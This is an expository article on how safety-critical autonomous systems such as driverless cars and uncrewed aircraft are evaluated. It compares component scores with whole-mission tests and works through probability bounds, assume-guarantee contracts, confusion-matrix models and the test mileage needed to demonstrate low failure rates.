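# End-to-End and Component-Level Evaluation of Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems

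## What is tested: parts, whole systems and missions

A safety-critical autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions and can kill people or cause heavy losses when it chooses badly. Examples include driverless cars, uncrewed aircraft and many spacecraft. Before anyone relies on such a machine, its developers, buyers and regulators want evidence that it is acceptably safe and does its job. Engineers can measure each part on its own with a component metric, such as the share of pedestrians that a car's detector finds. They can also run a mission-level or end-to-end test, in which they send the complete system, with its operators and supporting systems, on a whole mission and judge it by the outcome. Most specialists want both and disagree about how much weight each should carry.

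The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses "autonomy" to mean that people have delegated a task to a machine, and treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a way of carrying out that task. The department wants testers to judge an AI component mainly by measures of performance, such as accuracy. For an autonomous system, it emphasizes measures of effectiveness, which record whether the system accomplishes its task in its real setting.

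### A medical delivery

A hypothetical uncrewed aircraft that carries a medical kit to a casualty on a hillside has software with four main parts. Detection marks people in the camera images. Tracking links those marks from one image to the next and estimates where each person is. Planning chooses a route and a drop spot, and flight control turns the route into motor commands. Driverless cars have much the same chain, plus detailed maps and predictions of what other road users will do.

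The aircraft's work is one part of a longer sequence. Someone makes an emergency call, a dispatcher decides to send the aircraft and passes on a location, and a crew launches it. The aircraft then flies out, finds the casualty, delivers the kit and returns. Testers call such a sequence a mission thread, which *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines as an end-to-end series of steps that achieves a mission. The four software parts have no role in the call or the dispatch, but a mistake in either can delay help as much as a mistake in the air.

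### Levels of testing

The smallest thing that testers usually score is a single trained model. Suppose the detector runs on a set of aerial photographs that show 200 people, and it marks 220 places, of which 190 really hold a person. Its recall, the share of people it found, is 95%, and its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is about 86%. Such tests are easy to repeat on many thousands of images. But the score belongs to one trained model, and the detector that flies may differ slightly from the one that was tested on a workstation. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, warns that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. It also asks evaluators to consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model for another computer.

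Testers can then connect the detector to its camera and tracker and check whether this perception subsystem gives a steady, correct position for the casualty. Some faults appear only at this stage. For example, a detector with excellent recall can still give the tracker outdated positions if it takes two seconds to process each image. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore includes tests that run the software in real time on its intended onboard computer, to confirm that it makes decisions in time for the vehicle to act on them.

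Another weakness of ordinary detection metrics is that missing one person lowers recall by the same amount whether that person is the casualty or a walker two fields away. Some researchers have therefore scored perception by its effect on the planner. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced such a score for driverless cars, and crowd workers who compared detector outputs for the same scene agreed with it significantly more often than with existing metrics. One objection, in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), is that the method uses the size of the change in the planned path as a guide to the harm. This can mislead, because a false alarm might send the medical aircraft on a harmless detour of 100 metres, while a missed power line might shift its path by only two metres but make it hit the wire. The 2023 proposal instead uses the values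 that some planners explicitly assign to their options. Both methods bring a component score closer to what matters on the mission, but neither requires a vehicle to move.

A test of the integrated vehicle shows, at least in simulation, whether the whole aircraft reaches a given point to drop the kit and whether it hits anything. For cars, *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous driving scenarios, gives collision rate and route completion as the typical system-level measures. According to *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021), component tests scale well but miss the interactions among components. System tests capture these interactions, but a complete driving system is too complex for formal verification, the mathematical proof that it will behave safely throughout its operating conditions.

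A mission-level test adds everything else the casualty depends on: the caller, the dispatcher, the launch crew, the radio link and the software that passes coordinates between them. Engineers call this a system of systems because its members are independent but produce the result only together. *End-to-End Testing*, from the Pentagon's operational-test office (DOT&E), points out that the aircraft can meet all its requirements and the mission can still fail because of another system. For example, the dispatch software might round off a coordinate and send a faultless aircraft to the wrong side of a ridge.

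Integration tests check whether parts work together, without running a whole mission. The Department of Defense guidebook calls them "necessary but not sufficient" for autonomous systems. They are not sufficient because the whole system can show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that engineers could hardly predict from the behaviour of its parts. For example, a gust might tilt the aircraft and swing the camera's view, so that the tracker loses the casualty. The planner then orders a search turn, which tilts the aircraft again. Every part has met its specification, but the aircraft has not delivered the kit. A bench test that joins camera to tracker, or planner to flight control, would not produce this loop, because the loop needs all four parts and the wind.

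### Terms that cut across the levels

A safety claim applies to the conditions a system was designed for, including places, weather and traffic. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. For the medical aircraft, they might be hill country in daylight, with moderate wind and no icing. Tests of parts, whole systems and missions can all sample these conditions well or badly. A detector's score on summer photographs and a series of successful summer missions are both weak evidence about performance in snow.

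Tests also differ in whether the system's outputs affect what happens next. In an open-loop, or offline, test, the software runs on recorded data, which its outputs cannot change. In a closed-loop, or online, test, its outputs affect what follows, either in a simulator or in the world. Suppose the detector briefly misses the casualty. On a recording from an earlier flight, the aircraft keeps heading for the casualty anyway, and the next images give a larger, clearer view, so the miss has almost no effect. In a closed loop, the planner might turn the aircraft away, and the detector would never get that better view. Writing about cars, Zhong and colleagues make the general point that a simulation built from recorded data quickly becomes unrealistic once the car leaves its recorded path.

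Authors do not always use these terms this way. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) applies "closed-loop" to an evaluation that includes the planning software as well as perception. By the definition above, this is an open-loop test of two parts, because the data were recorded and neither the vehicle's actions nor other road users' reactions could change. Using recordings also limited the method to planners that decide from the current frame alone.

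Verification and validation are also easily confused. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets the user's need. If the specification requires the aircraft to drop the kit within five metres of a chosen point, testers can verify this by measuring the distance. To validate the system, they would have to find out whether a bystander can reach a kit five metres away, perhaps across a stream, and use it in time. Both terms also have narrower meanings. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction on operational testing defines them only for models and simulations. There, verification compares a simulation with its developer's description, and validation compares it with the real world. In machine learning, "validation data" are examples that developers use to tune a model during training, so a model can pass this kind of validation without any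 user having tried it.

Defence ministries and their suppliers also distinguish developmental tests, which show whether a system meets its written specifications, from operational tests, which show whether typical users can accomplish the mission with it under realistic conditions. *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (National Research Council, 2010) describes the conditions of developmental tests as generally benign, with a laboratory setting and the developer's personnel. For operational tests, it lists an independent test agency, realistic conditions and typical users. *Reliability Growth* (National Academies, 2015) discusses a gap between the reliability of systems in the two kinds of test and proposes ways to reduce the number of reliability problems that first appear in operational testing.

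The distinction between parts and missions corresponds only loosely to the distinctions between verification and validation and between developmental and operational tests. For the Department of Defense's business systems, the department's *HSI 5000.89 TE* (2023) calls for developmental tests in which actual operators work through end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment. The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) describes early operational assessments in which typical users try out a single component. According to SEBoK's *System Validation*, an article in an online reference work on systems engineering, engineers may validate every element as they produce it, and only the final validation needs the completely integrated system. The term "developmental" or "validated" in a test report therefore doesn't show how much of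 the system was tested.

### Three uses of "end-to-end"

The phrase "end-to-end" has at least three current uses. From here on, "end-to-end test" means a test of a whole mission thread, as it does for operational testers.

Machine-learning engineers use "end-to-end" to describe a design. In an end-to-end driving system, one neural network replaces the separate modules and maps sensor data to control commands. Zhong and colleagues give a lane-following system as an example. A medical aircraft of this design would have no separate detector to evaluate. Its developer could still test the network in open loop, by comparing its commands on recorded flights with those of a human pilot. The network could do well on many such tests without ever being tested end to end.

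Programme managers may use "end-to-end" to describe a schedule. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends an "end-to-end autonomy T&E process" (test and evaluation) that begins when officials write the requirements and continues through deployment and maintenance. The early stages consist largely of tests on isolated components, so a contractor could follow the process faithfully for a year and have only detector scores to report.

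### The disagreement and the evidence

Some specialists hold that only mission outcomes can justify deployment, because the failures that matter arise between parts, or between the machine and the people around it, and component scores don't capture them. Others answer that whole-system tests can never be numerous enough. The Department of Defense guidebook puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other factors in the billions to trillions, and a few hundred flights sample almost none of them. These specialists would rely instead on testing parts in bulk and on an argument about how the parts combine. Still others build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their evidence includes component tests, simulations and a smaller number of missions. The guidebook takes this combined position, but it also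 accepts arguments for the other two. It states that opaque machine-learned components make comprehensive system-level testing necessary, and also that the number of possible interactions effectively rules such testing out. Much depends on whether anyone can show that parts that do well separately will do well together.

The guidebook's method for combining the evidence starts with large batches of cheap tests on the most important components. Testers rule out the conditions in which the system is sure to fail or sure to succeed, then run the expensive, realistic tests in the remaining conditions. For the medical aircraft, that might mean many thousands of simulated searches, followed by a few dozen flights at dusk over broken woodland. If the flights contradict the simulation, the testers look for the flaw in the simulation, fix it and repeat the cycle with more of the system included. This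 method saves many flights, but it relies on the simulation to choose them, so testers may never fly in the conditions that would expose a danger nobody modelled, such as the loop of gusts and search turns.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Mathematical argument can show what component scores imply about the whole system, and how many successful missions would support a given claim, but only under stated assumptions. A common one is that parts fail independently, which is false when one cause disables several parts. For example, fog can blind the camera and also ground the rescue helicopter that was the backup. Controlled experiments can directly test the link between component scores and performance in operation by measuring both for the same software, but the results cover particular software and usually come from a simulator. Field trials include real weather and real users,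 but in small numbers. Accident investigations, such as the inquiry into the failed 2019 flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, can trace a loss back to a test that nobody ran, but they cannot show how often the same omission did no harm. The operating records of driverless fleets provide rates over long distances, but only for systems already in service and in the cities their operators chose. Standards and contracts are a different kind of evidence, showing what developers must prove and what buyers have agreed to pay for.

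## Theory: when component scores predict the behaviour of the whole

Suppose the medical aircraft's four software parts have each done well in separate tests. Each flight involves 20 encounters with obstacles such as trees, masts and power lines. In each encounter, detection succeeds with probability 0.99, tracking with 0.98, planning with 0.99 and flight control with 0.995. If any part fails once, the mission ends. An engineer who knows only these figures can say little about how often the casualty gets the kit.

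### One set of scores, many mission rates

Multiplying the four scores gives the aircraft a probability of 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 96%, of getting through one encounter. A mission has 20 encounters in a row, so the probability of getting through all of them is about 40%. This calculation assumes, without support from any of the four scores, that failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one point makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely.

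Without it, the scores still imply that 1,000 flights with 20,000 encounters will have, on average, 200 detection failures, 400 tracking failures, 200 planning failures and 100 flight-control failures, or 900 in all. They don't determine which flights the failures fall in. If every failure falls in a different flight, 900 flights fail and the success rate is 10%. This is the lowest possible rate, because each failure can ruin only one flight.

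Now suppose the failures coincide as far as possible. Tracking can fail at most 20 times in one flight, so its 400 failures are spread over at least 20 flights. If all the other failures fall in those same 20 flights, the remaining 980 succeed, which gives the highest possible success rate, 98%.

The 10% floor comes from the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, here 20 × 0.045 = 0.9. The 98% ceiling holds because the probability that several things all go right can't exceed the probability of the least likely one.

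Most of this range comes from possible dependence between encounters. If encounters are independent, but the parts may fail together or separately within each one, the mission rate lies between 40% and 67%. If the parts are independent within an encounter, but bad encounters may cluster in the same flights, it lies between 11% and 96%. It is therefore most useful to find out whether the conditions that cause failures persist through a flight. Fog can produce a common-cause failure by impairing several parts at once, and it can keep impairing them for the next 19 encounters.

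Clustering helps this aircraft because any single failure loses the flight, and further failures on that flight do no extra damage. Backups reverse the effect. Suppose the aircraft has two cameras that each miss 1% of obstacles, and it needs only one of them to detect an obstacle. If the cameras fail independently, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 times, but if they always fail together, for example in fog, both miss it once in 100 times. Engineers therefore need to know how the parts combine before they can tell whether assuming independence is cautious or rash.

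### Harmless errors and fatal ones

Real detectors make errors all the time and most have no effect, whereas the example treats every failure as fatal. Suppose that two detectors have the same recall of 95% on 1,000 images of a mast, taken at ten images a second. One misses every twentieth image, and the tracker easily bridges each gap of a tenth of a second. The other misses 50 images in a row, so the aircraft cannot detect the mast for five seconds.

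An object's position and movement matter too. Detector ratings commonly use average precision, which summarizes precision across recall levels and counts every object equally. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weight each object by its danger instead. They give it three scores, for how close it is now, how close it will pass and how soon. Each score is 1 − (x/Z)², where x is the distance or time and Z is a user-chosen cut-off beyond which the score is zero. The weight is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), where a, b and c are the three scores, so one high score is enough to give an object a high weight.

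With cut-offs of 20 metres for both distances and 8 seconds for the time, a car 10 metres away that will pass within 2 metres in 2 seconds has a weight of almost 1. A car 18 metres away and receding has a weight of 0.19. Missing the approaching car therefore counts about five times as much as missing the other.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied this to nine detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, with 1,500 combinations of cut-offs. The ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within half a metre of the real car, and in 1,425 when it could lie up to four metres away. The detector with the best average precision lost first place in several of the settings they reported in detail, though by small margins. The choice of score can therefore change which detector a buyer would pick, but testing whether a vehicle would drive more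 safely with the new winner takes an experiment with a moving vehicle.

### Chaining guarantees from part to part

Component tests are more useful when engineers record the conditions under which each result holds. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers write a contract for each part, stating that if its inputs meet an assumption, its outputs will meet a guarantee. They then check that each part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumption, which lets them derive a claim about the whole system.

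*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an automatic emergency brake. The perception contract guarantees that the estimated distance to the car ahead is accurate within a set error. The control contract guarantees full braking whenever that estimate is below a danger threshold, and the vehicle contract guarantees a given loss of speed under full braking. A computer-checked proof shows that a car meeting all three contracts keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

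Each contract can rest on a different kind of evidence. Vin and colleagues prove the control contract mathematically and assume the braking performance, because it could be measured separately. Perception takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The median is accurate whenever two of the readings are, so when both conditions hold, it is accurate regardless of the camera's error. All the simulated tests can therefore be run under the remaining conditions.

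Vin and colleagues' software combines the results using the union bound. If two contracts hold with probabilities p and q, both hold with probability at least p + q − 1, regardless of how their failures depend on each other. They report stronger guarantees than they got from testing the whole system in simulation with the same computing budget. Developers who retrain one part need to repeat only the work that involves it. But the sensor models were simple, and the guarantee covers only the simulated car. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

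A component satisfies its contract whenever the contract's assumption is false, so the laser meets its contract in a snowstorm whatever distance it reports. Someone therefore has to show that the assumptions hold in service, which is impossible for an assumption that was never written down. For example, when dispatch software rounds off a coordinate, both it and the aircraft may meet their contracts because neither contract mentions decimal places. Accurate perception is a common assumption of this sort. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), controller designers often assume that the estimates the controller receives are at least correct in the long run.

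Learned components bring another difficulty, because no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a person. Engineers can require a detector to report every person within 40 metres, but they can only check this on test images, and the detector will sometimes fail. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that when it does, contract methods cannot measure how safe the system still is.

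Feedback can make the chain circular, as in the medical aircraft's loop of gusts and search turns. The tracker needs flight control to keep the camera steady, but flight control can do so only while the tracker supplies a steady position. Engineers can avoid this circularity by showing that an aircraft in a safe state will still be in one a moment later, and then starting it in a safe state. This works well when each step is certain to preserve safety, but badly when it is only likely to. If each step preserves safety with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and there are ten steps a second, the chance of a ten-minute flight without a lapse is about 0.25%.

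### From a confusion matrix to the chance of stopping

A more promising treatment of imperfect detectors is to calculate what their errors do to the vehicle. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a detector gives each label to each kind of object. Their main example describes a rather poor detector looking at a sidewalk:

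| Detector's label | Pedestrian really there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Badithela and colleagues turn this table into a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Here a state is the car's position and speed. The road has 65 cells, with the sidewalk beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop in an earlier cell. They write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

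At each step the detector labels the sidewalk, and the controller treats the label as correct. If the label is "pedestrian", the controller follows a plan that stops the car in cell 56. If it is "other object", the car slows to one cell per step and drives on, and if it is "nothing", the car speeds up to its limit. The speed can change by only one unit per step. In the chain for a scene with a pedestrian, each state of the car is linked to the next state that each label would lead to. The probability of that move is the label's entry in the pedestrian column, or the sum of the entries if more than one label leads to the same next state. A standard program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the chance that the car meets the requirement.

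A car that starts at speed 10 can stop in cell 56 only if it slows down at every step, because 10 + 9 + 8 and so on down to 1 makes 55 cells. In each of the first nine steps, the car slows if the label is "pedestrian" or "other object", which has probability 12/15. The last step requires "pedestrian", which has probability 10/15. The probability of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, which misplaces the decimal point.) Although the detector recognizes two pedestrians in three, the car stops for only about one in eleven. With the same detector, a car limited to speed 1 has a 67% chance of stopping, because it can stop in a single step and only the last label matters.

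Developers often tune detectors for high recall to improve safety, even though this causes more false alarms. In this example, higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but less likely to drive on when there was none. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximizing either recall or precision can't satisfy all the requirements.

The scene is static, and the chain draws each label independently of the previous one. A real detector that fails to recognize a pedestrian in a dark coat will probably fail again a tenth of a second later. If the detector gave the same label at every step, the fast car would stop 67% of the time instead of 9%, because it needs ten good labels in a row and would get either all of them or none.

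Watson and colleagues reduce this problem by building separate confusion matrices for separate conditions. They studied TaxiNet, a neural network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane on the centreline of a taxiway. It estimated the aeroplane's heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. They computed the worst-case probability that the aeroplane would stray too far from the line within 40 time steps, assuming it was very likely to start in the right position. This was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. A single matrix for all the images gave 0.307, about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and little more than half the figure for a dark one. But within each lighting condition, their model still samples each error independently of earlier ones.

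### Braking without independence

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) presents an argument that doesn't assume errors are independent. A car drives at a constant speed along a straight, one-lane road where stationary obstacles sometimes appear. It brakes when its estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle falls below a threshold. This threshold is longer than the braking distance, and the perception system produces several more estimates while the car covers the extra distance. The car can hit the obstacle only if every one of those estimates is too high.

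A crash requires all the estimates to fail together, so the chance of one is no greater than the failure rate of the most reliable estimate. The aircraft's 98% ceiling comes from the same rule, applied to successes instead of failures. Suppose the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If obstacles appear less than once per 100 km, and the most reliable estimate fails less than once in 1,000 obstacles, then the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001 per kilometre and the car meets the target. Both figures come from samples and may be wrong. If each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, then by the union bound the chance that either is wrong is at most 10%.

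The argument is attractive because it needs only modest amounts of data, whereas testing the whole car on the road would require far longer distances. For a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 km of road on which to count obstacles are needed. If obstacles and perception failures are really half as frequent as their respective limits, each of the two samples has at least an 80% chance of proving that the frequency it measures is below its limit. Both must succeed to prove the target with 90% confidence, which has about a 64% chance of happening if the samples are independent. Any car can be used to count obstacles, and the count remains valid when developers change the perception system.

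They also reverse the argument to show that a car is unsafe. Here they assume independent errors, the most favourable case for the car that they consider plausible. Suppose that the car makes four estimates of each obstacle and that each estimate fails for at least 30% of obstacles. All four then fail with probability at least 0.0081. With one obstacle per 100 km, that means at least about eight collisions per 100,000 km. If the car misses its target even under this assumption, it needs redesign.

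Component data can't show where a system falls between these two cases. If each of four estimates fails once in 100 obstacles, the collision rate could be as high as ten per 100,000 km or, if the errors are independent, as low as one per ten billion km. Only data on whether the estimates fail together would narrow that range. The example also treats false alarms as harmless, though in traffic a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision. Vaicenavicius and colleagues present it as a teaching example and concede that brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare opaque systems for rare combinations of conditions.

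### From missed images to crashes

Safety cases for driverless cars include claims about crash rates, but detectors are tested on images. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an earlier template for safety cases, which includes sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate. The paper proposes a "linkage argument" to fill such gaps.

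One method estimates a vehicle's crash rate from hazardous misperception patterns, each of which combines a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that can cause a crash in it. For each pattern, the method multiplies how often the situation arises by how often the detector makes those errors in it and how often a crash then follows. It adds up the results and includes an allowance for patterns that nobody has identified. If weather or crowding affects the detector, the method uses a separate error rate for each condition.

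In the worked example, a detector using laser scans at ten frames a second must detect a stopped car ahead. The vehicle's tracker drops an object after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Physics and simulation show that, in the worst case, a crash becomes unavoidable if the vehicle then fails to brake for five more frames. An approach at 40 km/h lasts at most 55 frames, so the dangerous event is 14 or more misses out of 55. Fewer misses are harmless, although each one would lower an ordinary recall score.

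On recorded frames with a car ahead, the detector missed that car 5.2% of the time in normal scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, which raises the figures to 6.7% and 11.0%. The margin is larger for crowded scenes because the data included only 67 such frames, compared with 1,479 normal ones. At these higher rates, if misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 misses in an approach is about 1 in 87,000 for normal scenes and 1 in 485 for crowded ones. Weighted by how common the scenes are, the overall upper limit is about 1 in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres, so this limit allows up to one crash per 5,000 km, which is far too many for a car on public roads.

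The breakdown shows where to look for improvement, which a single recall figure would not. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the calculated risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them. The cause is the shortage of crowded test frames, and collecting more would be cheap.

The weak point is the assumption that a detector's misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector saw each car either in every frame or in none, the limit for normal approaches would rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 15. The independence assumption therefore lowers the calculated risk by a factor of several thousand, and it is least credible for the unusual vehicles that worry safety engineers most.

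### Guarantees for learned components since 2025

Much recent work tries to replace such assumptions with measured limits on perception error. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticizes several earlier methods for lacking guarantees that account for the limited number of test examples. It instead uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets an error limit from held-out examples so that errors on new examples from the same conditions stay within it with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The technique requires no knowledge of how the neural network works.

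*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies such limits to a vehicle in motion. The method treats each perceived value as the true value plus an unknown error within the limit, and lets the limit vary with the vehicle's state. It then computes all the states the vehicle could reach within a set time and checks that none is unsafe. Because each step starts from the states that earlier errors could have produced, the calculation includes feedback. But the method requires engineers to know exactly how the controller works and how the vehicle moves.

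Error limits from one setting may not hold in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a step after engineers derive a safety guarantee from one set of runs. They check the guarantee against data from the setting where they plan to use the vehicle.

Full driving software is usually too complicated for calculations of this kind, so engineers simulate it instead. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the British company Five used perception error models, which imitate a detector's mistakes. The simulator feeds these mistakes to the planner, so it doesn't need to produce realistic camera images. Engineers can then see which errors lead to dangerous driving, but only if the model's errors cluster the way real ones do.

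Specialists still regard the general problem as unsolved. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) lists the step from component evidence to system-level claims among its open challenges. It also warns against merging proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations into a single confidence score, because these kinds of evidence differ too much in strength.

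### What to measure besides the scores

For the medical aircraft, the most valuable addition would be a breakdown of component scores by operating conditions. Suppose 5% of flights meet bad weather and account for 80% of each part's failures, while the average scores stay the same. If failures are independent within each kind of weather, the aircraft completes 83% of its missions in good weather and practically none in bad. The overall rate is 79%, about twice the original estimate of 40%, and the operator also learns to keep the aircraft on the ground in bad weather.

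That estimate still assumes independence within each kind of weather. To check that assumption, testers need to score all four parts on the same encounters and record the order of the failures as well as their number. They also need to know how many consecutive misses the tracker can bridge and how far the aircraft travels while it turns away, since these determine which errors are fatal. They need to know how often each kind of obstacle occurs on real routes, too.

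Some of this information can come from weather records, maps and physics, but testers can record joint failures only by running the four parts together. Even an argument based mainly on component scores therefore needs some runs of the complete aircraft, at least in a simulator.

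## Theory: how much whole-system testing would be enough

Flying the complete aircraft directly measures how failures combine over a mission, which component scores don't show, but it requires many flights. Suppose the developers of the medical aircraft fly 30 missions and every casualty gets the kit. An aircraft that fails one mission in 15 would still have about a one-in-eight chance of succeeding on all 30.

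### What a clean record proves

If missions fail independently, each with the same probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n) as the upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. After 30 missions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Showing with the same confidence that the aircraft succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 missions without a failure.

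The 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test of that length would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular aircraft's failure rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the testers knew beforehand.

Even a good aircraft may not pass this test. One that fails once in 200 missions, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 missions without a failure. One that fails once in 1,000 has a 74% chance. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then they need 473 missions to support the same claim.

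A delivery service might manage a few hundred test missions, but the bound is a much bigger obstacle when the failure is a death.

### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to driverless cars, with miles in place of missions. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Larger fleets, such as those now in service, can cover the same distance in less time.

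A perfect record is the best case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for cars that do have failures, and for less severe outcomes:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human one, after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate of the rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
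| Rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row shows the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing that a car is 20% safer, if it really is. If the car is only 5% safer, the figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles. Accepting less confidence doesn't reduce the mileage enough. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level the first figure is still about 64 million miles. The calculations also treat the human death rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

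All these figures assume that the test miles are a fair sample of the miles the cars will later drive. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (US Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw such a sample. An autonomous system's behaviour depends on its surroundings, its mission, its internal state and its training data, and nobody knows how often each combination will occur. They conclude that mission outcomes alone can't validate such a system, and that testers also need instruments that show how it reached its decisions. On this view, more test miles alone would not be enough to validate a self-driving car.

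### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced the same limit long before driverless cars. Civil airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

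Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long a test would take. If software fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Even if developers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, testing can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli of NASA tried this extrapolation with data from six experimental programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would be enough, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

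Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 units to 74,364, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054.

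They also give a simple rule for someone who has no other information about a program. After it has run for t hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore imply a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, but provide almost no evidence that the program will survive the next million.

The limit is weaker for software that seldom acts. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and testers can feed it ten a second, the average wait for a failure at the same level of reliability is 16 days. Such testing might suit some emergency systems, but flight control handles ten or more inputs every second. Engineers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety software fails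 less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and the plant must get the rest of its safety from separate equipment.

### What an update does to earlier miles

A developer who drove the 275 million miles would be testing many versions of the software, because it would change along the way. Monthly updates over 12.5 years would produce 150 versions, each driven about 1.8 million miles. Even if the latest version drove its 1.8 million miles without a death, those miles alone would not rule out a death rate 150 times the human rate.

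Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, take the strict view that changing a single line of the planning code means starting the testing again. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, a fix can introduce a new fault, and the earlier test results put no limit on how bad that fault could be.

To use miles driven before an update as evidence for the new version, the developer has to assume a limit on how much the update raises the death rate. If the increase is at most d deaths per mile, the bound for the new version is the old bound plus d. But d must then be well below one in 100 million, and driving can't establish that any faster than it established the original claim, so the limit has to come from an analysis of the change.

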